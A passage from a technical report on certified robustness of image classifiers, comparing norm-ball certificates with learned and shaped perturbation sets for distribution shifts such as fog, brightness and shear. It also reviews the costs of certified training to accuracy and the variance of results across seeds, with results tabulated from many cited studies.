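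The guarantee assumes that the shift changes no labels and that the chosen transformation can produce every shifted image. Successive transformations must also add together, as brightness changes do, and the user must have a limit on the average shift. The bound is most useful when engineers know this limit before they have enough labelled images from the new conditions to measure accuracy directly. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work because they measure distance with formulas chosen beforehand.

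On CIFAR-10, two of their certificates don't depend on the size of the shift. For hue, the classifier first rotates the colours by a random angle anywhere on the colour wheel. All hue-shifted versions of an image then produce the same distribution of random copies, so the shift causes no loss in accuracy. The certified accuracy is 87.9% for any hue shift. For colour shifts, the classifier keeps one random colour channel, rescales it and discards the others, which gives a certified accuracy of 87.1%. Both methods remove the information that the shift changes, which works only when that information matters little for the task.

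Computing a certificate with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence takes about 25 seconds. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so if the samples came from it, the confidence applies to those images rather than to all similar photographs. Extending the guarantee to all similar photographs would add only about one percentage point of uncertainty.

### Changed correlations and exact probabilities

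A shift can also break a correlation that a classifier relies on. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measures how this affects ordinary smoothing when the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. When the colour of the digits mostly matched the class during training but the opposite class during testing, accuracy was 21% and the average certified radius was 0.07, compared with 72% and 0.37 for digits without colour.

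GLEAN, presented in 2025, trains an encoder to keep the features that determine the label, such as shape, and adds noise to those features. The encoder never increases the distance between two inputs, so a radius in feature space is also valid for pixels. Its theorem extends the certificate to new domains, assuming that the relation between these features and the label does not change. The theorem gives no way to check that the encoder has found the right features, so the reliability of the extension depends on how well the encoder was trained.

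*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the sampling error by computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network is safe when its input follows a known normal distribution. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability, using samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to guide the splits.

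In the two-unit example, let the inputs be independent and normal around (2, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier is right wherever both inputs exceed 0.25, a region with probability 93.30%. It is wrong wherever x₁ exceeds 0.25 and x₂ is below it, a region with probability 6.68%. The probability of a correct answer is therefore between 93.30% and 93.32%, and calculating these bounds requires no random sampling.

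Their benchmarks include the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket. High-dimensional inputs such as images would need far too many boxes. The method might suit learned perturbation sets better, because Wu and colleagues' codes have only eight coordinates and the generator's training already assumes a normal distribution for them. If the verifier could handle the generator, the method would bound the share of a learned shift on which the classifier labels a given image correctly.

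## What each kind of certificate says about the other

In general, a norm-ball certificate for a road-sign classifier does not cover fog, nor does a fog certificate cover small malicious edits.

### Containment

A certificate covers every input in its perturbation set, so it also covers every subset. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set, so if set B includes even one image that set A leaves out, a classifier can be right on all of A and wrong on that image. A particular classifier may be right on both sets, but showing this takes a second proof.

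In the two-unit network, adding the same number b to both inputs at (2, 1) gives s = 1.5 + 2b, so the answer stays correct for every b from 0 to 5. This brightness certificate covers the point (7, 6), far outside the largest certifiable square, which has a radius of just under 0.75. It does not cover (2, 0.2), where lowering only the second input by 0.8 makes the classifier wrong.

The mismatch is greater for images. Wu and colleagues use codes with eight coordinates, so each learned set is a surface of at most eight dimensions in a space of 784 or 3,072 pixel values. Such a surface cannot contain a ball of any size, so a proof over it never implies a norm-ball certificate.

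A ball can contain a shaped set, but it usually has to be very large. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reports an average certified Euclidean radius of 0.6 for a smoothed ImageNet classifier. The brightness change of 0.62 in the TSS example moves a photograph about 400 times that distance. A ball of radius 0.6 contains uniform brightness changes only up to 0.0015, less than half of one step on the usual 256-level scale.

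Containment also helps only when both certificates apply to the same classifier. A vote over noisy pixels and a vote over noisy latent codes are different classifiers, even if they use the same network. A certificate for one gives no guarantee for the other, however large the certified set is.

### Radii in different units

A latent radius depends on the image and the generator, so no fixed factor converts it into a pixel radius or into another generator's latent radius. Wong and Kolter trained several generators on the same CIFAR-10 corruptions but paired the images differently. When they always paired a corrupted image with its clean original, half of the codes lay within 3.9 of the centre. When they paired two corrupted versions of the same image, the median distance was 10.8 and three quarters of the codes lay beyond 7.9. A certified radius of 3.9 therefore covers half of the changes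 for one generator and less than a quarter for the other. Part of the difference may be real, since turning fog into snow can be a bigger change than adding snow to a clear image, but neither the share of changes covered nor the reason it differs can be determined from the radius alone.

### Coverage as a common measure

Coverage, the share of real shifted inputs that lie in the certified set, means the same thing for every kind of set. Suppose that white haze is equally likely to have any density from 0 to 0.5, and take an image with at least one black pixel. Haze of density h raises that pixel's value by h, so a largest-change ball of radius 2/255 contains the hazy image only up to a density of about 0.008. The ball's coverage is therefore 1.6%, compared with 60% for a formula certificate for densities up to 0.3.

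The ranking depends on which inputs we count. If the shift is sensor noise of at most 2/255 per pixel, the ball covers all of it and the haze certificate covers almost none.

For a learned set, a first estimate of coverage is the probability that the prior distribution gives to the certified region. In a latent space with two coordinates, a Euclidean ball of radius r holds a share

1 − e^(−r²/2)

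of a standard normal distribution. That is 0.5% for a radius of 0.1 and 12% for a radius of 0.5. These figures don't apply to the certificates of Wu and colleagues, whose proofs cover boxes with eight coordinates. A box is much less likely to contain a random code, because all eight coordinates have to be small at once. On the other hand, if the generator ignores some coordinates, only the remaining ones matter:

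| Coordinates that affect the image | Region | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | interval | 8% | 16% | 38% |
| 2 | Euclidean ball | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| 8 | box | 1 in 620 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,200 |

A certificate at 0.5 could therefore cover over a third of the generated images or almost none. Shear has only one parameter, its strength, so a generator could in principle use just one coordinate, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many theirs uses.

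Even coverage calculated correctly from the prior may be far from the real coverage. Wong and Kolter's latent space has about 500 coordinates, so a random code from the prior typically has a length of about 22, and practically no random code is shorter than 10.2. The calculated coverage at radius 10.2 would therefore be practically zero, but three quarters of the real corruptions have codes within that radius.

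This is probably because they measured the distance to the mean of the encoder's distribution rather than to a random draw from it. A random draw moves every coordinate away from the centre, but the mean can stay there in any coordinate that carries no information about the corruption.

The radii of 2.7 to 10.2, which reach between a quarter and three quarters of these corruptions, are only loosely comparable with the 0.1 to 0.5 that Wu and colleagues certified, so the smaller radii don't imply that those certificates cover almost nothing. Euclidean length grows with the number of coordinates. A code of length 3.9 spread evenly over 500 coordinates moves each one by only 0.17, so it would fit in a box of radius 0.2. The shifts also differ, since one generator learned twelve corruptions at their highest severity and the others each learned a single change at varying strengths.

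Held-out pairs of clean and altered images give a better estimate. For each pair, an engineer can compute the code of the change and check whether it lies within the radius certified for that clean image. The published figures allow a rough calculation. Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of the test images at a radius of 3.9, and half of the corruptions have codes within that distance of the centre. If whether an image is certified is independent of how far the corruption's code is from the centre, the certificates cover about 20% of the corrupted images. None of these images show snow, frost or fog, so engineers should calculate coverage separately for each kind of shift. The estimate is also too high, because the generator only approximates real corrupted images. Norm balls avoid this error because a program can measure the distance between the two images directly.

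### Whether norm-ball robustness helps with shifts

A shifted image outside the ball has no certificate, but a network trained to withstand small pixel changes might still handle it better. The evidence is mixed. Wong and Kolter took two CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against norm-ball attacks, and tested them on the twelve corruptions. They also searched the learned set for the images most likely to cause mistakes:

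| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images | Under attack, latent radius 2.7 | Under attack, latent radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| Against Euclidean balls | 74.4% | 58.4% | 20.6% |
| Against largest-change balls | 71.2% | 60.2% | 23.6% |

Norm-ball training helped a lot at the small radius, which covers mainly mild blurs and compression. At a radius of 10.2, where the set also contains weather effects, most of the benefit disappeared. Training on the learned set itself kept accuracy at 55.6% at that radius. The networks came from different groups, so other differences in training may account for some of the gaps. Wu and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they verified shear at a small radius of 0.1, where norm-ball training raised the certified share from 62.4% to 73.8%.

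Results are less favourable under larger shifts. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains and tested them on an unseen one. In the table, "attacked" means accuracy under a strong set of attacks that change each colour value by at most 2/255.

| Data | New domain, ordinary training | New domain, norm-ball training | Training domains, norm-ball training, attacked | New domain, norm-ball training, attacked |
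|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in several styles) | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras at new sites) | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue images from a new hospital) | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

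In all five cases, the network with norm-ball training was less accurate in the new domain than the ordinary network. Resistance to small pixel changes did not make these networks resistant to a change of style, place or equipment.

The last two columns show whether resistance to pixel attacks remains after the move. Some of it usually does, but a hospital that checks only standard accuracy can miss the loss. At the new hospital, standard accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.4%, while accuracy under attack fell by 22 points.

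### Certificates around shifted images

A system can also certify a new norm ball around each shifted image it receives. If the image is a foggy photograph, the certificate covers small changes to that photograph, but it does not show that the classifier still labels it correctly despite the fog.

Alhamoud and colleagues measured these certificates with randomized smoothing. On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes was only about 6% smaller in the new domain. For the unseen hospital, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS. Visual difference between domains predicted these changes poorly. By a standard measure of similarity between image collections, photographs differed most from the other PACS domains, yet the certificates for shifts in position had a larger average radius on photographs than on the training domains.

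Sun and colleagues found much larger losses on corrupted images. They grouped fifteen corruptions by spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail, such as pixel noise, and low for gradual changes across the image, such as fog. The table gives the average certified radius for networks with standard noise training, counting each wrong answer as a radius of zero.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
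|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG compression) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle frequency (mostly blurs) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low frequency (fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.155 |

On low-frequency corruptions, the radius fell by 35% for CIFAR-10 and 74% for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the training noise, which is equally strong at every frequency, whereas natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Relative to the photograph, the noise therefore mainly alters fine detail, and training exposes the network to little change at low frequencies. They found the same weakness with artificial single-frequency patterns, so it is not limited to one set of corruptions. Robust networks without certificates stayed accurate on the low-frequency images, which suggests that the images were still recognisable.

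The two studies' results, 6% and 74%, are less contradictory than they appear. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their average as covering correctly classified images, so it may exclude images that the network misclassifies in the new domain, which Sun and colleagues' average includes. The shifts also differ, and a network trained on three artistic styles has already seen more variety than one trained only on clear photographs.

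### Balls that contain a different object

A small ball leaves out most realistic changes, and enlarging it eventually brings in images that should have a different label. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within L∞ distance 0.5 of every possible image. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so it cannot have certificates at radius 0.5 for images of two different digits.

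Problems start well before that. At a radius of 0.4, an editor can fade a white stroke to 0.6 brightness and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested how often such edits change what people see. A program took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

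| Radius | Successful edits, program | Successful edits, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested the edited images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images edited by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but the specification requires the wrong answer on these images. At this radius, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a lower certified accuracy than this network.

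No choice of radius removes both faults. Turning a 3 by a few degrees can change pixels at the edge of a stroke by almost 1, while a 3 edited into a 5 may differ from the original by at most 0.4 at any pixel, so every ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains the turned 3 also contains the 5.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a better distance would be very hard to find. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by storing one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. A domain-adaptive perturbation set is easier to define because it has to contain only one kind of change, not every image with the same label. It can still include changes that alter the label, such as a 180-degree rotation that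 turns a 6 into a 9.

How much changed labels inside a norm ball matter depends on the ball's radius. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, which is more than twelve times the 2/255 used in many certificates. For ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of Euclidean size 19, about thirty times the average radius of 0.6. At the radii researchers now certify on photographs, the changes a ball leaves out are a much bigger problem than changed labels.

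Even in a small ball, a counterexample can fail to be a real error if the original image is ambiguous. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples from α,β-CROWN at radii of 0.03 to 0.05. In one, the original is a 0 that already looks rather like a 6, and the network classifies the perturbed image as a 6. A domain expert would probably not count this as an error. To judge thousands of cases, they replaced the expert with a group of nine classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose.

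By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one MNIST network and 1.95% for one CIFAR-10 network were not real errors. The researchers also checked these cases by eye and corrected the counts to 79 of 695 for MNIST (11%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%). When they allowed the MNIST network to give any label the group had accepted for the original image, the share of doubtful counterexamples fell to 3%. The number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of about 1,000. Ambiguous originals therefore make certified accuracy slightly too low, and the edited digits make it too high at large radii.

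### Why norm balls remain useful

A norm ball is defined without training or any data beyond the image itself, so a poorly trained generator can't distort it, though it may still be the wrong set for an application. Two groups that certify different networks on the same images at radius 2/255 have proved the same property of each, and anyone can check it without a copy of a generator.

Generators are also a poor replacement for balls where balls fit well. Wong and Kolter tried to learn a largest-change ball of radius 0.3 on MNIST from examples. The closest image they could find in the learned set had an error of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for a random image from the set. For rotated, scaled and shifted digits, the closest image had a fifth of the error of a random one. A short code can't capture independent changes to hundreds of pixels because those changes have no simple pattern.

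Coverage is the wrong measure against an attacker, who follows no distribution and needs only one input that fails. If a certificate covers 99% of natural changes, an attacker can search the other 1%. A norm ball covers every edit available to an attacker who can alter each pixel slightly, including edits nobody has thought of. It also covers accidental changes within its radius, whatever their cause, such as rounding when software saves a file.

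A road-sign classifier may face both fog and tampering, and separate certificates for the two do not cover a small edit to a foggy image. To cover that case, a proof must hold for every image produced by applying any fog density from zero upwards and then any pixel change up to ε. Such a proof implies both separate certificates, because these images include those with only fog and those with only pixel changes. It is also harder to obtain, as Duong and colleagues found when they added pixel noise to blur.

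## What certified robustness costs in accuracy

A network that withstands more altered inputs often classifies fewer unaltered ones correctly. Three separate losses contribute to a low certified accuracy:

- The robustness cost is the standard accuracy that a network gives up when it learns to withstand altered inputs.
- The verifiability cost is the further accuracy that it gives up to become easy to verify.
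- The proof gap is the share of inputs on which the network is robust but the verifier can't prove it, because its bounds are too loose or its time runs out.

The shape of the perturbation set mainly affects how much accuracy the network loses in becoming robust, because it determines which altered inputs the network has to handle. A set with few parameters can also narrow the gap between actual and provable robustness, as the brightness layer did.

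### Training a network to be verifiable

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within the perturbation set and trains the network on the result. The search may miss the worst change, so a low training error does not guarantee robustness. Certified training uses bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the worst-case error, and trains the network to lower that bound. Most current methods propagate intervals. Linear bounds are tighter but produce worse networks, apparently because they make the training objective harder to optimise.

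Interval training favours networks whose intervals are tight, which restricts what they can compute. At (2, 1) with a radius of 0.5, intervals failed to prove the two-unit classifier robust because they missed that the terms in x₁ cancel. The simpler network

s = 2 ReLU(x₂) − 0.5

needs no cancellation, and intervals give its exact minimum of 0.5. But it assigns the point (−1, 1) to class A, whereas the original network assigns it to B. If class B has inputs near that point, the simpler network gets them wrong, and this loss is a verifiability cost.

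Recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a network called the student to minimise

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

The attack loss compares the student's output on an attacked image with a teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design. The weight α chosen for CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the student became too hard to verify.

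### Current figures for norm balls

The table compares the students with their teachers, using largest-change balls. "Attacked" means accuracy under a standard group of strong attacks. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Data and radius | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
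| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

For each teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The teachers' certified accuracy may therefore be close to zero, which would make their proof gap almost as large as their accuracy under attack.

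The students' proof gaps are much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the gap is at most the difference between attacked and certified accuracy, which is 3.3 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255. It may be smaller, because the attacks could have missed some real counterexamples. In exchange, the students lose standard accuracy, with a verifiability cost of 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255.

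Melis and colleagues do not report an ordinarily trained network, but they did train a network of the same design to copy a teacher's outputs on unaltered images only. It reached 89.89% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robustness therefore lowered standard accuracy by at least 1.2 points at 2/255 and 16.3 points at 8/255.

Other designs can change how much accuracy is lost. SortNet, a network built so that its scores can change only slowly as pixels change, has 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Both are higher than the student's, but at 2/255 SortNet is worse on both measures. The CIFAR-10 network from the first section, with 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, is slightly better than the student on both.

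### Tuning and luck

Every certified training method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods on one pair of figures can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the settings at which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. For example, the rival method CC-DIST has 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so neither it nor Melis and colleagues' student is better on both measures. Pure interval training, at 67.49% and 55.99%, is worse than both methods on both measures.

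Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned each method's settings and often found better ones than its developers had published. When all methods were tuned the same way, recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii.

Results also vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. Melis and colleagues trained three networks per method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was 0.15 points for their own method, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for the older MTL-IBP. Their average lead over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is 0.37 points, so differences between seeds alone could produce a lead that size.

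The variation can be far greater without certified training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten ordinary MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. All ten had a standard accuracy of about 99.5%. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Networks with high certified rates on the first 50 images also had high rates on the other 50.

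For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. At some radii, the results on the two halves of the test images were only weakly related. With 100 images, chance differences between images could account for up to about 5 points of the variation, so distinguishing good networks from those that scored well by chance would require a larger test.

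Le and Cao conclude that this variation exceeds most of the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. If the deviations of less than one point in Melis and colleagues' test are typical, the comparison is unfair to methods that train for verifiability. It is more relevant to the learned perturbation sets in this report, because Wu and colleagues verified classifiers that had no certified training.

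### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that for some data, no training method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. In a version with round numbers, the strong feature is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, but has the wrong sign in 5% of inputs. The 10,000 weak features are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

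An attack within a largest-change ball of radius 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a class A input by 0.06. This gives the features the mean of class B, and this classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. Such a small change cannot reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the first classifier's standard accuracy with the second's robustness. With these numbers, any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this kind of result as a reason robust training can seem to use data inefficiently, since it has to discard features that help with ordinary inputs.

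David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele argued in the same year that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when every altered input could occur in use and belongs to the same class as the original. A perfect classifier labels all such inputs correctly, so an error on one is an ordinary mistake that a large enough test set would reveal. Robustness to these changes is then a form of generalisation, the ability to handle new inputs, and training for it could even raise standard accuracy.

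The premise that the class stays the same fails in the weak-feature example. After the attack, a class A input looks just like one of the 5% of class B inputs whose strong feature has the wrong sign. A typical attacked input is more than three million times as likely to belong to class B as to class A. The specification therefore requires the wrong answer, much as it did for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited. One could defend the example by arguing that people decide what a photograph shows, and that they don't notice changes of 8/255. On this view, the weak features are useful clues that people ignore, and a robust classifier has to give them up.

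A shaped set may leave such clues intact. Suppose that half of the weak features are higher in class A and half are higher in class B. A classifier can then compare the averages of the two halves, and a change in brightness doesn't affect the comparison because it adds the same amount to every feature. Accuracy stays at 99.87% under any such change, while a ball of radius 0.06 still reduces it to 0.13%. But in the original example, where all the weak features are higher in class A, a uniform change of 0.06 reduces accuracy as much as the ball does. Robustness to a realistic set of perturbations therefore avoids a large loss of accuracy only if the perturbations leave enough information to tell the classes apart.

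The generalisation argument also needs a premise about the worst case. Suppose each photograph has 100 realistic versions, and a classifier has an independent 1% chance of misclassifying each one. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it gets all 100 versions right for only 37% of photographs. These errors are ordinary mistakes, but correcting nearly all of them may take much more data or a larger network. A network that is too small may have to misclassify some common images to get the rare ones right.

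Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give every point the label of the nearest image in the dataset. An image altered by at most ε is still closer to its original than to any image of another class, so it keeps the right label. Yang and colleagues found that standard datasets meet this condition at the usual values of ε, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods.

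However, separation between the collected images does not guarantee separation between all possible images. Two inputs drawn at random from the weak-feature example almost certainly differ by more than 0.12 in at least one of the 10,000 features, so a collection of them also meets the condition for a radius of 0.06. A classifier could memorise the collection and be robust on every input in it, but the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved would still apply to new inputs.

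The corresponding condition for shaped sets is that the perturbation sets of two images with different labels never overlap. Full-density haze violates this condition because it turns every road sign into the same block of colour. Limiting the haze to densities at which people can still read the signs would restore the separation.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study problems with two classes when the classifier can be as complex as necessary. They prove that, for a small radius ε, the distance between the robust classifier's boundary and the best possible boundary for unaltered inputs is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the best boundary is. Reducing the radius by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this limit by a factor of 100 or 10. The result covers balls in any norm. It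 does not directly limit the loss in standard accuracy, which also depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

Training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists. *Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacked images near class boundaries, which it argues are too degraded to guide training well.

### Training on learned corruptions

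Wong and Kolter compared several ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier to handle image corruptions. The generator learned its perturbation set from the twelve known corruptions in the table. The new corruptions are a different blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation. The last column shows accuracy when an attack searches the learned set for the worst-case image within a radius of 3.9.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Under attack, radius 3.9 |
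|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Random images from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| Worst images found in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |
| Euclidean balls | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% |
| Largest-change balls | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |

Adversarial training on the learned set lowered standard accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 and 5.5 for the two kinds of ball, and gave the best result under attack. This agrees with the generalisation argument. So does the small difference in standard accuracy between the third and fourth rows, which compare training on the worst images with training on random ones.

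The comparison with norm balls is less exact than it looks from these figures. The two ball-trained networks came from other groups and were trained without corrupted images, and Wong and Kolter say that training against the tested threat should be expected to perform better.

Nor is training for the right shift always cheap. Training directly on the corrupted images cost 4.6 points, about as much as training on Euclidean balls. These images all had the highest severity, while the learned set also contains milder versions, which may explain the difference. (The text of the paper compares 66% for the learned set with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but the second figure is for a radius of 10.2. At the same radius of 3.9, it is 37.2%.)

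All the figures in the table come from attacks, and certified robustness requires a larger loss of accuracy. The smoothed network that was certified on 39.4% of images at this radius lost 8.5 points of standard accuracy compared with ordinary training, while the one that lost only 1.2 points was certified on 15.3%. A shaped set can thus make a network robust with little loss of accuracy, but proving that robustness can still require a large loss.

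The results for indoor lighting are also less favourable, because robustness reduced accuracy on realistic inputs even though the shaped set came from real photographs. A network trained on real photographs taken under all the lighting conditions correctly labelled 45.2% of pixels in the test scenes. Adversarial training on the learned set reduced this to 41.7%, but raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% against attacks that could use any lighting in the full set.

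In the tests by Erdemir and colleagues, uniform and covariance-shaped sets led to about the same standard accuracy.

### Proofs after four kinds of training

Wu and colleagues provide a comparison with deterministic proofs, for sheared MNIST digits. They trained the same small classifier in four ways:

- Ordinary training used unaltered digits.
- Invariant training looked for features whose relation to the label stays the same across different groups of data.
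- Ball training used the worst pixel changes found within a radius of 0.3.
- Shift-aware training used the worst sheared digits found with a generator.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on sheared digits | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Ball | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
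| Shift-aware | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Shift-aware training reduced standard accuracy by 0.7 points, and ball training reduced it by 0.9. With 10,000 test images, the 0.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The table therefore shows that shift-aware training achieves much more robustness to shear than ball training for about the same loss of accuracy, but not that the loss is smaller.

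The certified shares are not certified accuracies as defined in this report. Wu and colleagues tested each network on the first 500 images it classified correctly, so images it got wrong do not count against it. The property was also targeted, so the correct digit had to outscore only one particular wrong digit instead of all nine. Proving robustness against all nine would be harder and would probably lower the shares.

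Accuracy on samples is a poor substitute for a proof. The networks from invariant training and ball training were almost equally accurate on sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified twice as many images for the ball-trained network as for the other. Part of this difference may be a proof gap, because Wu and colleagues did not train any of the networks to be easy to verify.

Another result from the same paper suggests that these shares are not very stable. In the test of ten shifts, Wu and colleagues certified 76 of 100 images for shear at δ = 0.1, using an ordinarily trained classifier and a generator of the same designs. The targeted property used here should be easier to prove, but the share was only 62.4%. The test images, time limits or trained networks may have differed. The gap of nearly 14 points is larger than the 11.4-point gain from ball training, but smaller than the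 24.2-point gain from shift-aware training. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show how much of each gain is reliable.

### Shifts left out of training

A network that learns to ignore one kind of change may rely on features that another kind destroys. In the modified weak-feature example, a classifier that compares the two halves is unaffected by brightness changes but has no robustness to small independent changes. Robustness to the intended shift could therefore reduce robustness to other changes, which neither standard accuracy nor certified accuracy would measure.

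Wu and colleagues test only shear, so their comparison can't measure this loss. A shift-aware network might do worse than an ordinary one on rotated or blurred digits, or under pixel attacks.

Adversarial training on Wong and Kolter's learned set raised accuracy on three new corruptions from 68.1% to 89.9%, which is some evidence that learning about known corruptions helps with new ones. But each new corruption resembles some of the known ones, since both groups include blurs, weather effects and digital changes. Wong and Kolter left out the three noise corruptions altogether because those resemble norm-ball changes, so these results do not show whether training on fog and blur makes a classifier more vulnerable to sensor noise.

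The smoothed networks were less accurate on the new corruptions. Accuracy was about 84% at the two lower noise levels and 65.0% at the highest, 3.1 points below that of ordinary training. The network with the highest noise level still classified 84.7% of the images with known corruptions correctly. It certified the largest share of images at a radius of 3.9, but it also lost the most accuracy on shifts outside its training.

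Norm-ball training has a similar problem, since it reduced accuracy in every unseen domain Alhamoud and colleagues tested. A fair comparison would train separate networks of the same design for each perturbation set, using several seeds, and test them all on every shift, including small pixel changes.
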